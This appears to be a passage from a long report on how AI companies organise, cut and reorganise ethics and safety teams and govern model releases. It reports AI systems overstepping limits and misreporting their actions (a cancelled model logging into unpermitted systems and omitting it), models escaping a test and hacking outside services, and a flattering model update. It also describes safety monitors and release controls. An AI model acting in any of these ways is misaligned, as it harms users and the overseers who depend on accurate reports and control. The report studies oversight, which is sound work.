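The experiment shows that indifferent colleagues can notice more when someone gives them a reason to look. It is much weaker evidence that products will improve, because a researcher was present, each person took part only once, and only nine of the 25 people sent the follow-up survey replied. Stories chosen for severity may also draw attention to dramatic harms over common ones. Still, the lift story concerns the kind of harm to one person that an average would hide, so this method could cover harms that the quality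 argument doesn't cover.

### Is a narrow start good enough?

Ethics staff have good reason to start with whatever argument works. According to earlier research cited by Ahlawat and colleagues, security and privacy specialists also presented their concerns as business risks or product faults. Security specialists built tools for testing code and hoped engineers would adopt them because they were useful. Designers argued that making products work for neglected groups would attract new customers. Many large companies now review products for security, privacy and accessibility before release, and one interviewee described the responsible AI review as "just another thing" on that list. On this view, ethics staff can enter the process with a narrow argument and broaden their work later. Users also benefit from a fairer product, whichever argument persuaded the manager.

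These examples show that such work can become routine, but not that its scope grows. A security failure usually hurts the company as well as its customers, so security specialists can justify most of what they want by pointing to business risk. Accessibility has technical standards that a tester can check, and laws in many countries support it. Fairness in hiring is similar, because discrimination is illegal and measurable. The same is not true of the effect of automation on jobs, or of whether a company should build a product at all. Even the successful examples have limits. Deng and colleagues noted in 2023 that many developers and organisations still gave privacy and security a low priority.

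Ethics work sometimes expands from a narrow start. Optional reviews became compulsory, and one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content led to a broader project. But the narrow work can also replace the rest, as it did for the team that moved from transparency to compliance. None of these studies followed the same teams long enough to show which outcome is more common.

Staff disagree about how much to give up. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The interviewee regretted that this would never achieve anything radical, but thought product teams would otherwise ignore the advice. That is probably right for someone without authority. The approach works for a hiring system that needs better data, but not for a product whose main function is the problem. Wang and colleagues had similar doubts about the strategies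 they listed and did not fully endorse all of them.

A company could find out whether its routine checks affect decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues suggested counting how often someone approves an update that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. If 40 of 1,000 updates exceed the limit and the company releases 38 of them unchanged, the measure has little effect.

That count would leave out concerns that staff never raised. Some interviewees made their requests smaller because they expected product teams to refuse. This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions working against the ethics team. A company's record could look better as its staff became more discouraged and asked for less. A private list of the concerns that staff decided not to pursue, with their reasons, would show how much they had given up to get the rest accepted.

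## What happens when companies cut, merge or move these teams?

Ethics staff who rely on personal contacts to get products changed can lose those contacts in a single reorganisation. Since 2020, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all dismissed people whose job was to find harm in AI products, or broken up or moved their teams. The companies usually say that the work will continue elsewhere. The best figures on what happens after such changes come from Twitter, now X, where users waited longer for a response to reports of hate after the company cut its safety staff. But Twitter got a new owner and looser rules at about the same time, so the cuts may explain only part of the longer wait.

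### The record since 2020

| When | Team | People affected | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 and February 2021 | Google's Ethical AI team | Its two leaders | Ended their employment | It had accepted one leader's resignation, and the other had broken security rules |
| November 2022 | Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Nearly all of fewer than 20 | Dismissed them | The company was losing over $4 million a day |
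| March 2023, after a first cut in October 2022 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | About 30 at its largest | Moved most of them, then dismissed the last seven | The work was moving into product teams |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Not disclosed | Moved most to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure | Staff would be closer to the products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Not disclosed | Moved the members into other research teams after both leaders resigned | The work would become part of all its research |
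| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams | Not disclosed | Put them under a vice-president of research and safety | Faster training and releases had made coordination harder |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | No reported job losses | Divided the work by subject | OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| September 2026 | DeepMind's AI responsibility team | About 90 | Moved it to Google's global affairs division | It was part of a wider reorganisation |

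The dispute at Google began with a research paper that criticised the company's technology. Executives told Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru said the company then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation, according to Fortune (2021). Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

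In 2021, Twitter's machine-learning ethics team published a test showing that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones, which led the company to largely stop using it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off half its employees on 4 November. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) puts the loss to the moderation team, which polices posts, at 15%. The ethics team lost almost everyone. A social network has to remove illegal posts every day, but it can stop studying its own algorithms without customers noticing.

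Microsoft's ethics and society team showed designers how to apply the company's AI principles to particular products. According to the newsletter *Platformer*, an executive told the team in 2022 that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The team's last seven members lost their jobs in layoffs that cut less than 5% of Microsoft's workforce. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles and rules, so it still had a policy but fewer people to help product teams follow it.

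OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI broke up another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. In February 2026 it dissolved a third, called Mission Alignment, and gave its leader the title of chief futurist. Gizmodo reported that he resigned that July.

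Google, Twitter and Microsoft dismissed responsible AI staff, while OpenAI's safety researchers mostly moved to other teams or left by choice. This fits the idea that scarce skills give safety researchers more bargaining power. But these are only a few cases, and Meta also kept its responsible AI staff. Journalists report closures more readily than hiring, so the public record probably exaggerates how much companies have cut overall.

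### OpenAI and Google in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. In a memo explaining the change, seen by Maxwell Zeff of *WIRED*, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

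Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. The first attempt may not have worked, or the company may have decided against the arrangement and then returned to it.

The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi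 Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

OpenAI and the newspaper broadly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Their influence depends more on whether anyone combines their findings before a launch. A model might score just below the company's limits for both biology and hacking, and still be dangerous to release because an attacker could use both abilities together. Two specialists working separately could each approve it. If Jain or a committee reviews all the results together, losing the team name matters much less.

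Google moved its AI safety staff away from the people who build its models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that about 90 people would leave DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. These staff test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and study how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some had asked to move to research groups.

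In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team, an internal ethics watchdog, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said this would centralise governance, but some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, *WIRED* reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. By January 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to an OODA Loop article with the same title.

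Three months later, Google moved other responsible AI teams in the opposite direction. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that these teams would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the models helped in 2024, Google gave up some of that advantage in 2026.

### Access, independence and memory

Ethics and safety staff need access to a product while it can still change, some independence from the people who want to release it, and knowledge of what the company has already tried and decided. Firing them, spreading them among product teams and giving them a new boss affect these three things differently.

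Dismissing staff does the most damage to institutional memory. Suppose a fairness engineer discovers that a hiring system marks down mothers because it counts gaps in employment against applicants. The company removes employment gaps from the system, then dismisses the engineer. Two years later, a new product team adds them back because they improve overall accuracy. A written record would help only if someone on the new team knew to look for it.

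A dismissal can also make the remaining staff less independent. They may soften their own reports if they believe the company fired a colleague for criticising a product. They have less reason to if the company was losing money and cut whole departments. At Google, Gebru's departure followed a dispute about her research, so her colleagues had good reason to think the two were connected.

Staff who join product teams often gain early access to projects. A fairness engineer who sits with the developers can question the data in the first week. But the engineer's new manager wants to launch on time and also sets the engineer's pay. Institutional memory suffers too, because specialists in separate teams no longer compare notes. If five products use the same flawed model, five specialists may each patch their own product without realising that the fault lies in the model.

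A change of reporting line keeps the team and its knowledge together, at least until people start to leave. Its effect on access and independence depends on the new boss. OpenAI's merger should improve access, but it puts safety staff under someone who is also responsible for research. Google's transfer puts the testers under global affairs, which has its own reasons to prefer good news. A finding that a model gives useful help with a weapon would be awkward for a lobbyist arguing against stricter laws. The transfer does take the testers out of the laboratory's chain of command, which might seem to follow the lesson of the Columbia accident, that safety specialists should not answer to people responsible for the schedule.

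Critics can object to both moves without contradicting themselves, because neither company gave these staff a boss responsible only for safety. An organisation chart also doesn't show whether staff kept formal rights such as sign-off, which would help them more than a friendlier boss.

### What happened to users of X

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required X to answer questions about hate on its service. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives X's figures for the period before Musk bought the company and for the seven months after.

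| Measure | Before the purchase | After, up to 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff worldwide | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees and contractors | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Median response to a report about a tweet | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response to a report about a direct message | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |
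| Share of Australian reports of hate that Twitter upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% | −0.11 percentage points |

Users waited longer for responses to their reports, especially reports about direct messages. Twitter had automated tools to find hateful tweets but none for direct messages, where it relied entirely on user reports. A staff shortage would probably cause delays first where software did the least, so the pattern is consistent with the cuts causing some of the delay.

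Australian reports of hate also rose by 23%, from about 3,100 a day before the purchase to 3,800 afterwards, based on the totals divided by the number of days in each period. Even a full staff might have taken longer to answer them. The share of reports that Twitter upheld hardly changed, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated them. The cuts may have slowed the decisions without making them much worse, although Twitter upheld fewer than one report in a hundred in either period.

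These figures come from X, which eSafety found had not complied with its notice. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* says that several of the answers X gave by the deadline were incorrect, irrelevant or significantly incomplete, though X later supplied more information. X also evidently did not define "trust and safety" the same way throughout, since it counted 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region before the purchase but 2,053 content moderators there.

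Most of these staff enforced rules about what users could post, which is different from the machine-learning ethics team's work. The closest evidence about that team's work is X's answer that, as of May 2023, it ran no tests to reduce the risk of its recommendation system amplifying hate. Twitter's ethics team had earlier studied how the same system amplified political posts. It is unclear from X's answer whether anyone ran tests for hate before the cuts, so the answer is not evidence that they stopped because the team was gone.

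### Did the cuts increase hate speech?

Researchers outside the company measured what users posted. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that hate speech rose soon after the purchase. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, checked whether the increase had lasted. They collected English-language posts containing slurs at random times of day, then used software to discard those unlikely to be abusive. They read 100 of the remaining posts, and 91 were clearly harmful.

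The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Musk bought Twitter and stayed higher until at least May 2023. Overall activity rose by only 8%, so the share of posts that were hateful rose by about 39%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% for ordinary posts. But the increase in hateful posts began just before the purchase, and therefore before the layoffs. Hickey and colleagues did not attribute it to any particular policy.

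Twitter had also left most hate online under its previous owners. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied tweets posted on 21 September 2022, five weeks before Musk bought the company. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. The purchase and the layoffs fell within those five months, so the figure doesn't measure moderation under the previous owners alone. But earlier research on English tweets found that in 2020 Twitter removed only 3.6% of hateful ones within a month of posting.

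These low removal rates limit how much the layoffs could have directly increased the amount of hate online. If moderators were removing 20 of every 100 hateful posts, dismissing every moderator would leave 100 posts online instead of 80, an increase of 25%. That is only half the increase Hickey and colleagues found, and Twitter kept most of its moderators. The rest of the increase must have come from users posting more hate, perhaps because they no longer expected punishment. The layoffs may have encouraged that belief, but so may Musk's public promises to moderate less.

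Tonneau and colleagues also estimated what more staff could achieve. In their simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and people reviewed those at the top of the list. With the number of moderators that Twitter had reported, this prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. So hiring more moderators can greatly reduce engagement with hate, as long as the company wants them to enforce the rules.

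### Why the cause is hard to establish

By the end of 2022, Twitter had changed owners, halved its staff, dissolved the council of outside experts that advised it on safety, and begun letting banned users return. X told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. X did not monitor these accounts any more closely than others. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, called the combination of fewer staff and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm" and said the cuts had "coincided with" slower responses.

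The users may have changed too. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) proposed that the purchase itself would attract new or dormant users who sympathised with Musk's views. If so, hateful posts could have increased even with every moderator still in place. Other people left for rival networks, which could have raised the proportion of hateful posts without anyone posting more of them.

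Comparing regions could help separate these causes. Musk's ownership and the new rules affected every region, but the staff cuts were uneven. X's figures imply that the number of moderators fell by about 8% in the Asia-Pacific region and by about 31% elsewhere. If responses slowed much more for users whose moderators had gone, staffing would be a likely cause. The comparison would need to group moderators by the language they handled, since a moderator in Manila may review posts from Texas.

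The reorganisations at AI companies are even harder to assess. OpenAI changed its safety structure while it was also training models faster, shortening its release cycles and preparing to go public. If its next model behaved worse, the cause might be the new structure, the shorter schedule, or the model being capable of more kinds of harm.

### The people who stay

Very little research follows the people who remain on an AI ethics or safety team after a cut. Moharana and colleagues came closest, but they heard mostly from employees who had lost touch with their accessibility experts, not from the experts who had kept their jobs.

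Research on layoffs in general suggests that the remaining staff do worse work for a while. Teresa Amabile and Regina Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity during Downsizing*, studied a large high-technology company before, during and after a major round of layoffs. Creativity and most of the conditions that support it declined during the layoffs and recovered modestly later. An ethics team might suffer more, since its members need other people's cooperation as well as their own ideas. It might also recover more slowly, because a product team that has managed without its advice for six months may see no reason to ask for it again.

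Repeated changes of leadership add to the problem. OpenAI has had three heads of safety systems since 2024, counting Jain's interim appointment. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year, and of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the internal committee through which OpenAI ran its safety governance. A successor who reads the committee's minutes may still not learn which executive privately had doubts about a launch, or which promise a product team failed to keep.

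### Should safety be everyone's job?

Companies have a reasonable argument for moving specialists from a central team into product teams. A central team sees only some products, often late, and engineers may treat harm as that team's problem, just as Hale warned that managers left safety to safety officers. A specialist inside the product team can deal with a fault as it appears, and developers who work with that specialist every day may learn to notice similar faults. When Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, the executive in charge said the work was "evolving" towards the individual product teams.

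Microsoft had some evidence for this. In May 2023, two months after the closure, it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI across the company, just over a third of them full-time. The full-time group alone was larger than the ethics and society team had ever been. But the total doesn't show how many had the same skills as those who left, or how many had a say in the products that the team used to review.

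The number of people involved can also be misleading. Suppose a company breaks up a team of 20 full-time specialists and asks 100 engineers to spend 5% of their time on fairness. Five times as many people now share the responsibility, but they spend only as much time on it as five full-time employees would. They will probably spend even less just before a launch, when everyone is busy and fairness is the easiest task to postpone.

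To support its case, a company could publish the hours that staff spent on this work before and after the change, and say whether those hours count in performance reviews. It could also show that product teams now find problems earlier and fix more of them. Counting problems is not enough, because if recorded fairness faults fall from 50 one year to 20 the next, the products may have improved or fewer people may have been looking. Planting known faults and checking how many are found would help to tell these apart.

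Better still, a company could disperse the team in some divisions before others and compare how many faults reached users in each group. Someone would also have to check for faults that several products share, since those are the ones dispersed staff are most likely to miss.

OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, so the July merger did not end the influence of safety staff. One decision is not enough to tell whether the merger increased it, because OpenAI might have made the same choice under the old structure.

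### Do public resignations change anything?

Staff who disagree with a company can leave and explain why. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote an open letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the *New York Times*.

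There is no public sign that either resignation changed a product or a release. Sharma's letter was a general warning with no request for a specific change, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. Hitzig objected to a particular decision that OpenAI had already begun to carry out.

Earlier protests did have results, mostly in how companies treated their employees. After Gebru's departure, her team published a six-page letter asking Google to remove a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, from the team's chain of command. The Verge reported that Google did so in February 2021. The same week, according to CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, Google also announced that human resources staff would review sensitive departures, that it would more than double the staff who worked on retaining employees, and that senior managers' evaluations would take diversity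 into account. None of this gave the Ethical AI team more say over Google's products, and the company dismissed Mitchell on the day it announced the changes.

The OpenAI resignations of 2024 had a similar result. Reporters discovered that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. They could then speak more freely, which may help regulators and journalists. Less than two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI also created a board safety committee that included the chief executive, but it did not restore the Superalignment team.

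Some departures have causes other than protest. One person told Axios that OpenAI's departures in the summer of 2026 were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, while the company presented them as a change of focus. Outsiders who count every exit as a warning about safety will therefore overestimate how many people objected. Counting only open letters would miss people who objected but left quietly to protect their careers or their shares.

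Resigning also weakens the push for safety inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave first, an organisation loses the members most likely to press for improvement. A safety researcher who quits can no longer see the next model or argue about its release. Threatening to leave can be more useful than leaving, if the company believes the threat and would struggle to replace the researcher.

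A threat to quit is much stronger when many employees make it together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. Safety staff have never threatened to leave on a similar scale, and they would need the support of the engineers who build the models to do so.

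## When have safety or ethics staff stopped or changed a release?

Safety staff who stay at a company can sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on two internal safety tests. But testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not make the final decision on releases, and in most known cases the company also had a commercial or political reason to hold back the release.

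### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a company policy that covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research.

Each kind has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

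Suppose a new model scores above the preset mark in a hacking test. OpenAI's procedure then has six stages:

1. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
2. The group judges whether the model has really crossed the threshold, or asks for more tests.
3. Staff write a second report on how someone could still cause severe harm with the model, and how well the safeguards work.
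4. The group recommends a release, further checks or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The testers are on the second step of the five-step scale because the company has to hear their findings but can release the model anyway. The advisory group is nearer the third because its objections go straight to the chief executive. Even this position is insecure. Executives can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". They also appoint its chair and members, who serve one year at a time.

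OpenAI's board can stop a launch, and the company said in 2024 that the board and its safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee's members are directors, and the framework gives the advisory group no right to appeal to them if it is overruled. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an executive who overruled the group would have some trouble hiding it from the staff.

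### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer has had something close to a right to sign off on releases. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore someone so senior, but he also had an interest in the research going well. NASA's booster manager, who could waive his own launch constraints, had a similar conflict.

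Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now produces Risk Reports, which explain its reasons for going ahead with a model. Those reasons may include arguments about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds when rivals' models are already available. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and can choose most of the company's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. These changes give more power to the trust than to the staff who test models.

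Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's severe risks are acceptably small. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, says that a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepMind had already extended such reviews to large internal rollouts of some models. Managers hold this sign-off right, and the testers only supply evidence. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

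Microsoft's review of "sensitive uses" also covers the harms that responsible AI staff work on. Product teams must report any AI system that could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. A system that ranks job applicants would count because it affects who gets work. The Office of Responsible AI then reviews each case and can set conditions for the release.

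In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft said the reviewers had received more than 900 cases since 2019, including about 300 in 2023, nearly 70% of which involved generative AI. Product teams evidently use the procedure, but the number of cases doesn't show how many products the reviewers changed or refused.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Position of specialist staff |
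|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Testers on step 2, advisory group on step 3 at best |
| Anthropic | Testers, and outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | The board; the trust must also approve decisions based on marginal risk | Testers on step 2, the officer on step 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Google, its owner | Testers on step 2 |
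| Microsoft (sensitive uses) | Experts from across the company | Office of Responsible AI | Senior executives | Reviewers on or near step 4 |

None of these specialists can refuse a release without the risk that executives will overrule them, so none reaches the fifth step. The companies can also rewrite the rules. Google DeepMind's published list shows four versions in under two years.

The first three policies don't help a fairness engineer, because they were written for catastrophic risks, such as the deaths of thousands of people. A hiring system that marks women down does serious harm, but the policies don't cover it.

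### The cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

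Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) says one evaluation measured whether the model stayed within the work it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. For example, a model that did badly in the first might be asked to tidy up a customer database and also log in to the payroll system because that looked useful. If it did badly in the second as well, it might leave the login out of its summary.

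This is the best public evidence that safety staff can influence a major release, because their tests supplied the reason for the decision. It is weaker evidence that they have authority, because the Preparedness Framework gave the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The framework also sets no minimum standard for honesty. It requires safeguards against a misbehaving model once the model's abilities are dangerous enough, but lets the company judge how much misbehaviour is too much.

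The cancellation may have done OpenAI fairly little harm. The company had already launched GPT-6 Astra that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer for an improvement.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses don't want an unattended agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Safety staff can seldom argue that a safety problem also makes the product worse, but in this case they could. A model that works well for paying customers but could also help criminals would be a harder test of their influence.

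### The training pause of August 2026

In early August, OpenAI said its tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it slowed its work on the model. Finding security flaws is valuable to defenders as well as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

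The Preparedness Framework already required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more limited response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra experiments had to wait for more secure computer systems, but experiments that already met the new requirements could continue.

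This did not clearly break the rule, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. It said only that it could not rule this out, in a statement quoted on a page from the office of US Representative Lieu. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It launched the model that month with stronger safeguards.

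OpenAI reached its own highest warning level, decided what safeguards that level required, and released the model within about seven weeks of the warning. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but OpenAI was setting the standard for a model it wanted to sell.

OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a sum. It said its new monitoring system, which looks for signs of trouble inside a model as it works, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model on monitored work.

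The system also gives staff an unusual power to pause training and testing. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike NASA's managers during Columbia's last flight, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The rule gives these teams no similar power over a launch.

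OpenAI had another reason to act besides the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

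Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. But the company had begun pausing risky work immediately after the break-in. American lawmakers were also calling for controls, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so OpenAI singled out that model because of the tests. It probably tightened security for other models at the same time because of the break-in.

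### Two smaller restrictions

Anthropic responded differently at first. Days before OpenAI announced the details of its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its own investigation had uncovered the problem. Staff influence could explain the suspension, but fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could explain it just as well, because outsiders' systems were at risk. The suspension also limits safety testing, since testers who can't connect a model to the real internet learn less about how it will behave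 there after release.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run, the second delay in four weeks. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Testers have a good argument for waiting in such cases, because a company can withdraw an online service but not a model that people have copied to their own computers. But OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its model, because a Chinese company, Moonshot, had introduced a rival the same week. OpenAI released the model in August.

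### Warnings that did not stop a launch

In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures. According to *Platformer*, the team warned in a memo that users could type an artist's name and get images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team thought this could threaten artists' livelihoods and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would sell their work to people who searched for them.

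Employees told *Platformer* that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in some countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes than the team had asked for.

The team had followed the usual advice for people without authority by presenting the harm as a risk to the company and proposing specific remedies. But Microsoft's leaders were in a hurry, and the law on imitating an artist's style was unsettled, so a lawyer could not simply say the changes were required.

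A company can also bypass a review, and the right to approve a release is of little use to reviewers who don't know about it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to approve major uses of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it to the *New York Times* in 2024.

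The clearest case of a company overriding its testers is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, after widespread complaints.

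The people who favoured the launch could support their case with figures, while the testers were relying on a feeling. OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong choice and changed its review process. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and users seemed pleased.

### When companies loosen their own rules

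A company can give testers influence without giving them a veto by publicly promising in advance how it will respond to their results. If it has said it will stop training a model that fails a certain test, an executive who wants to continue after a failure has to break that promise.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in the February 2026 revision, according to Axios. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

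This argument has some merit. A company that stops alone doesn't stop its rivals, and may lose the customers and researchers that give it influence over the industry. A company with a fixed trigger for stopping may also be tempted to design tests that will never set it off.

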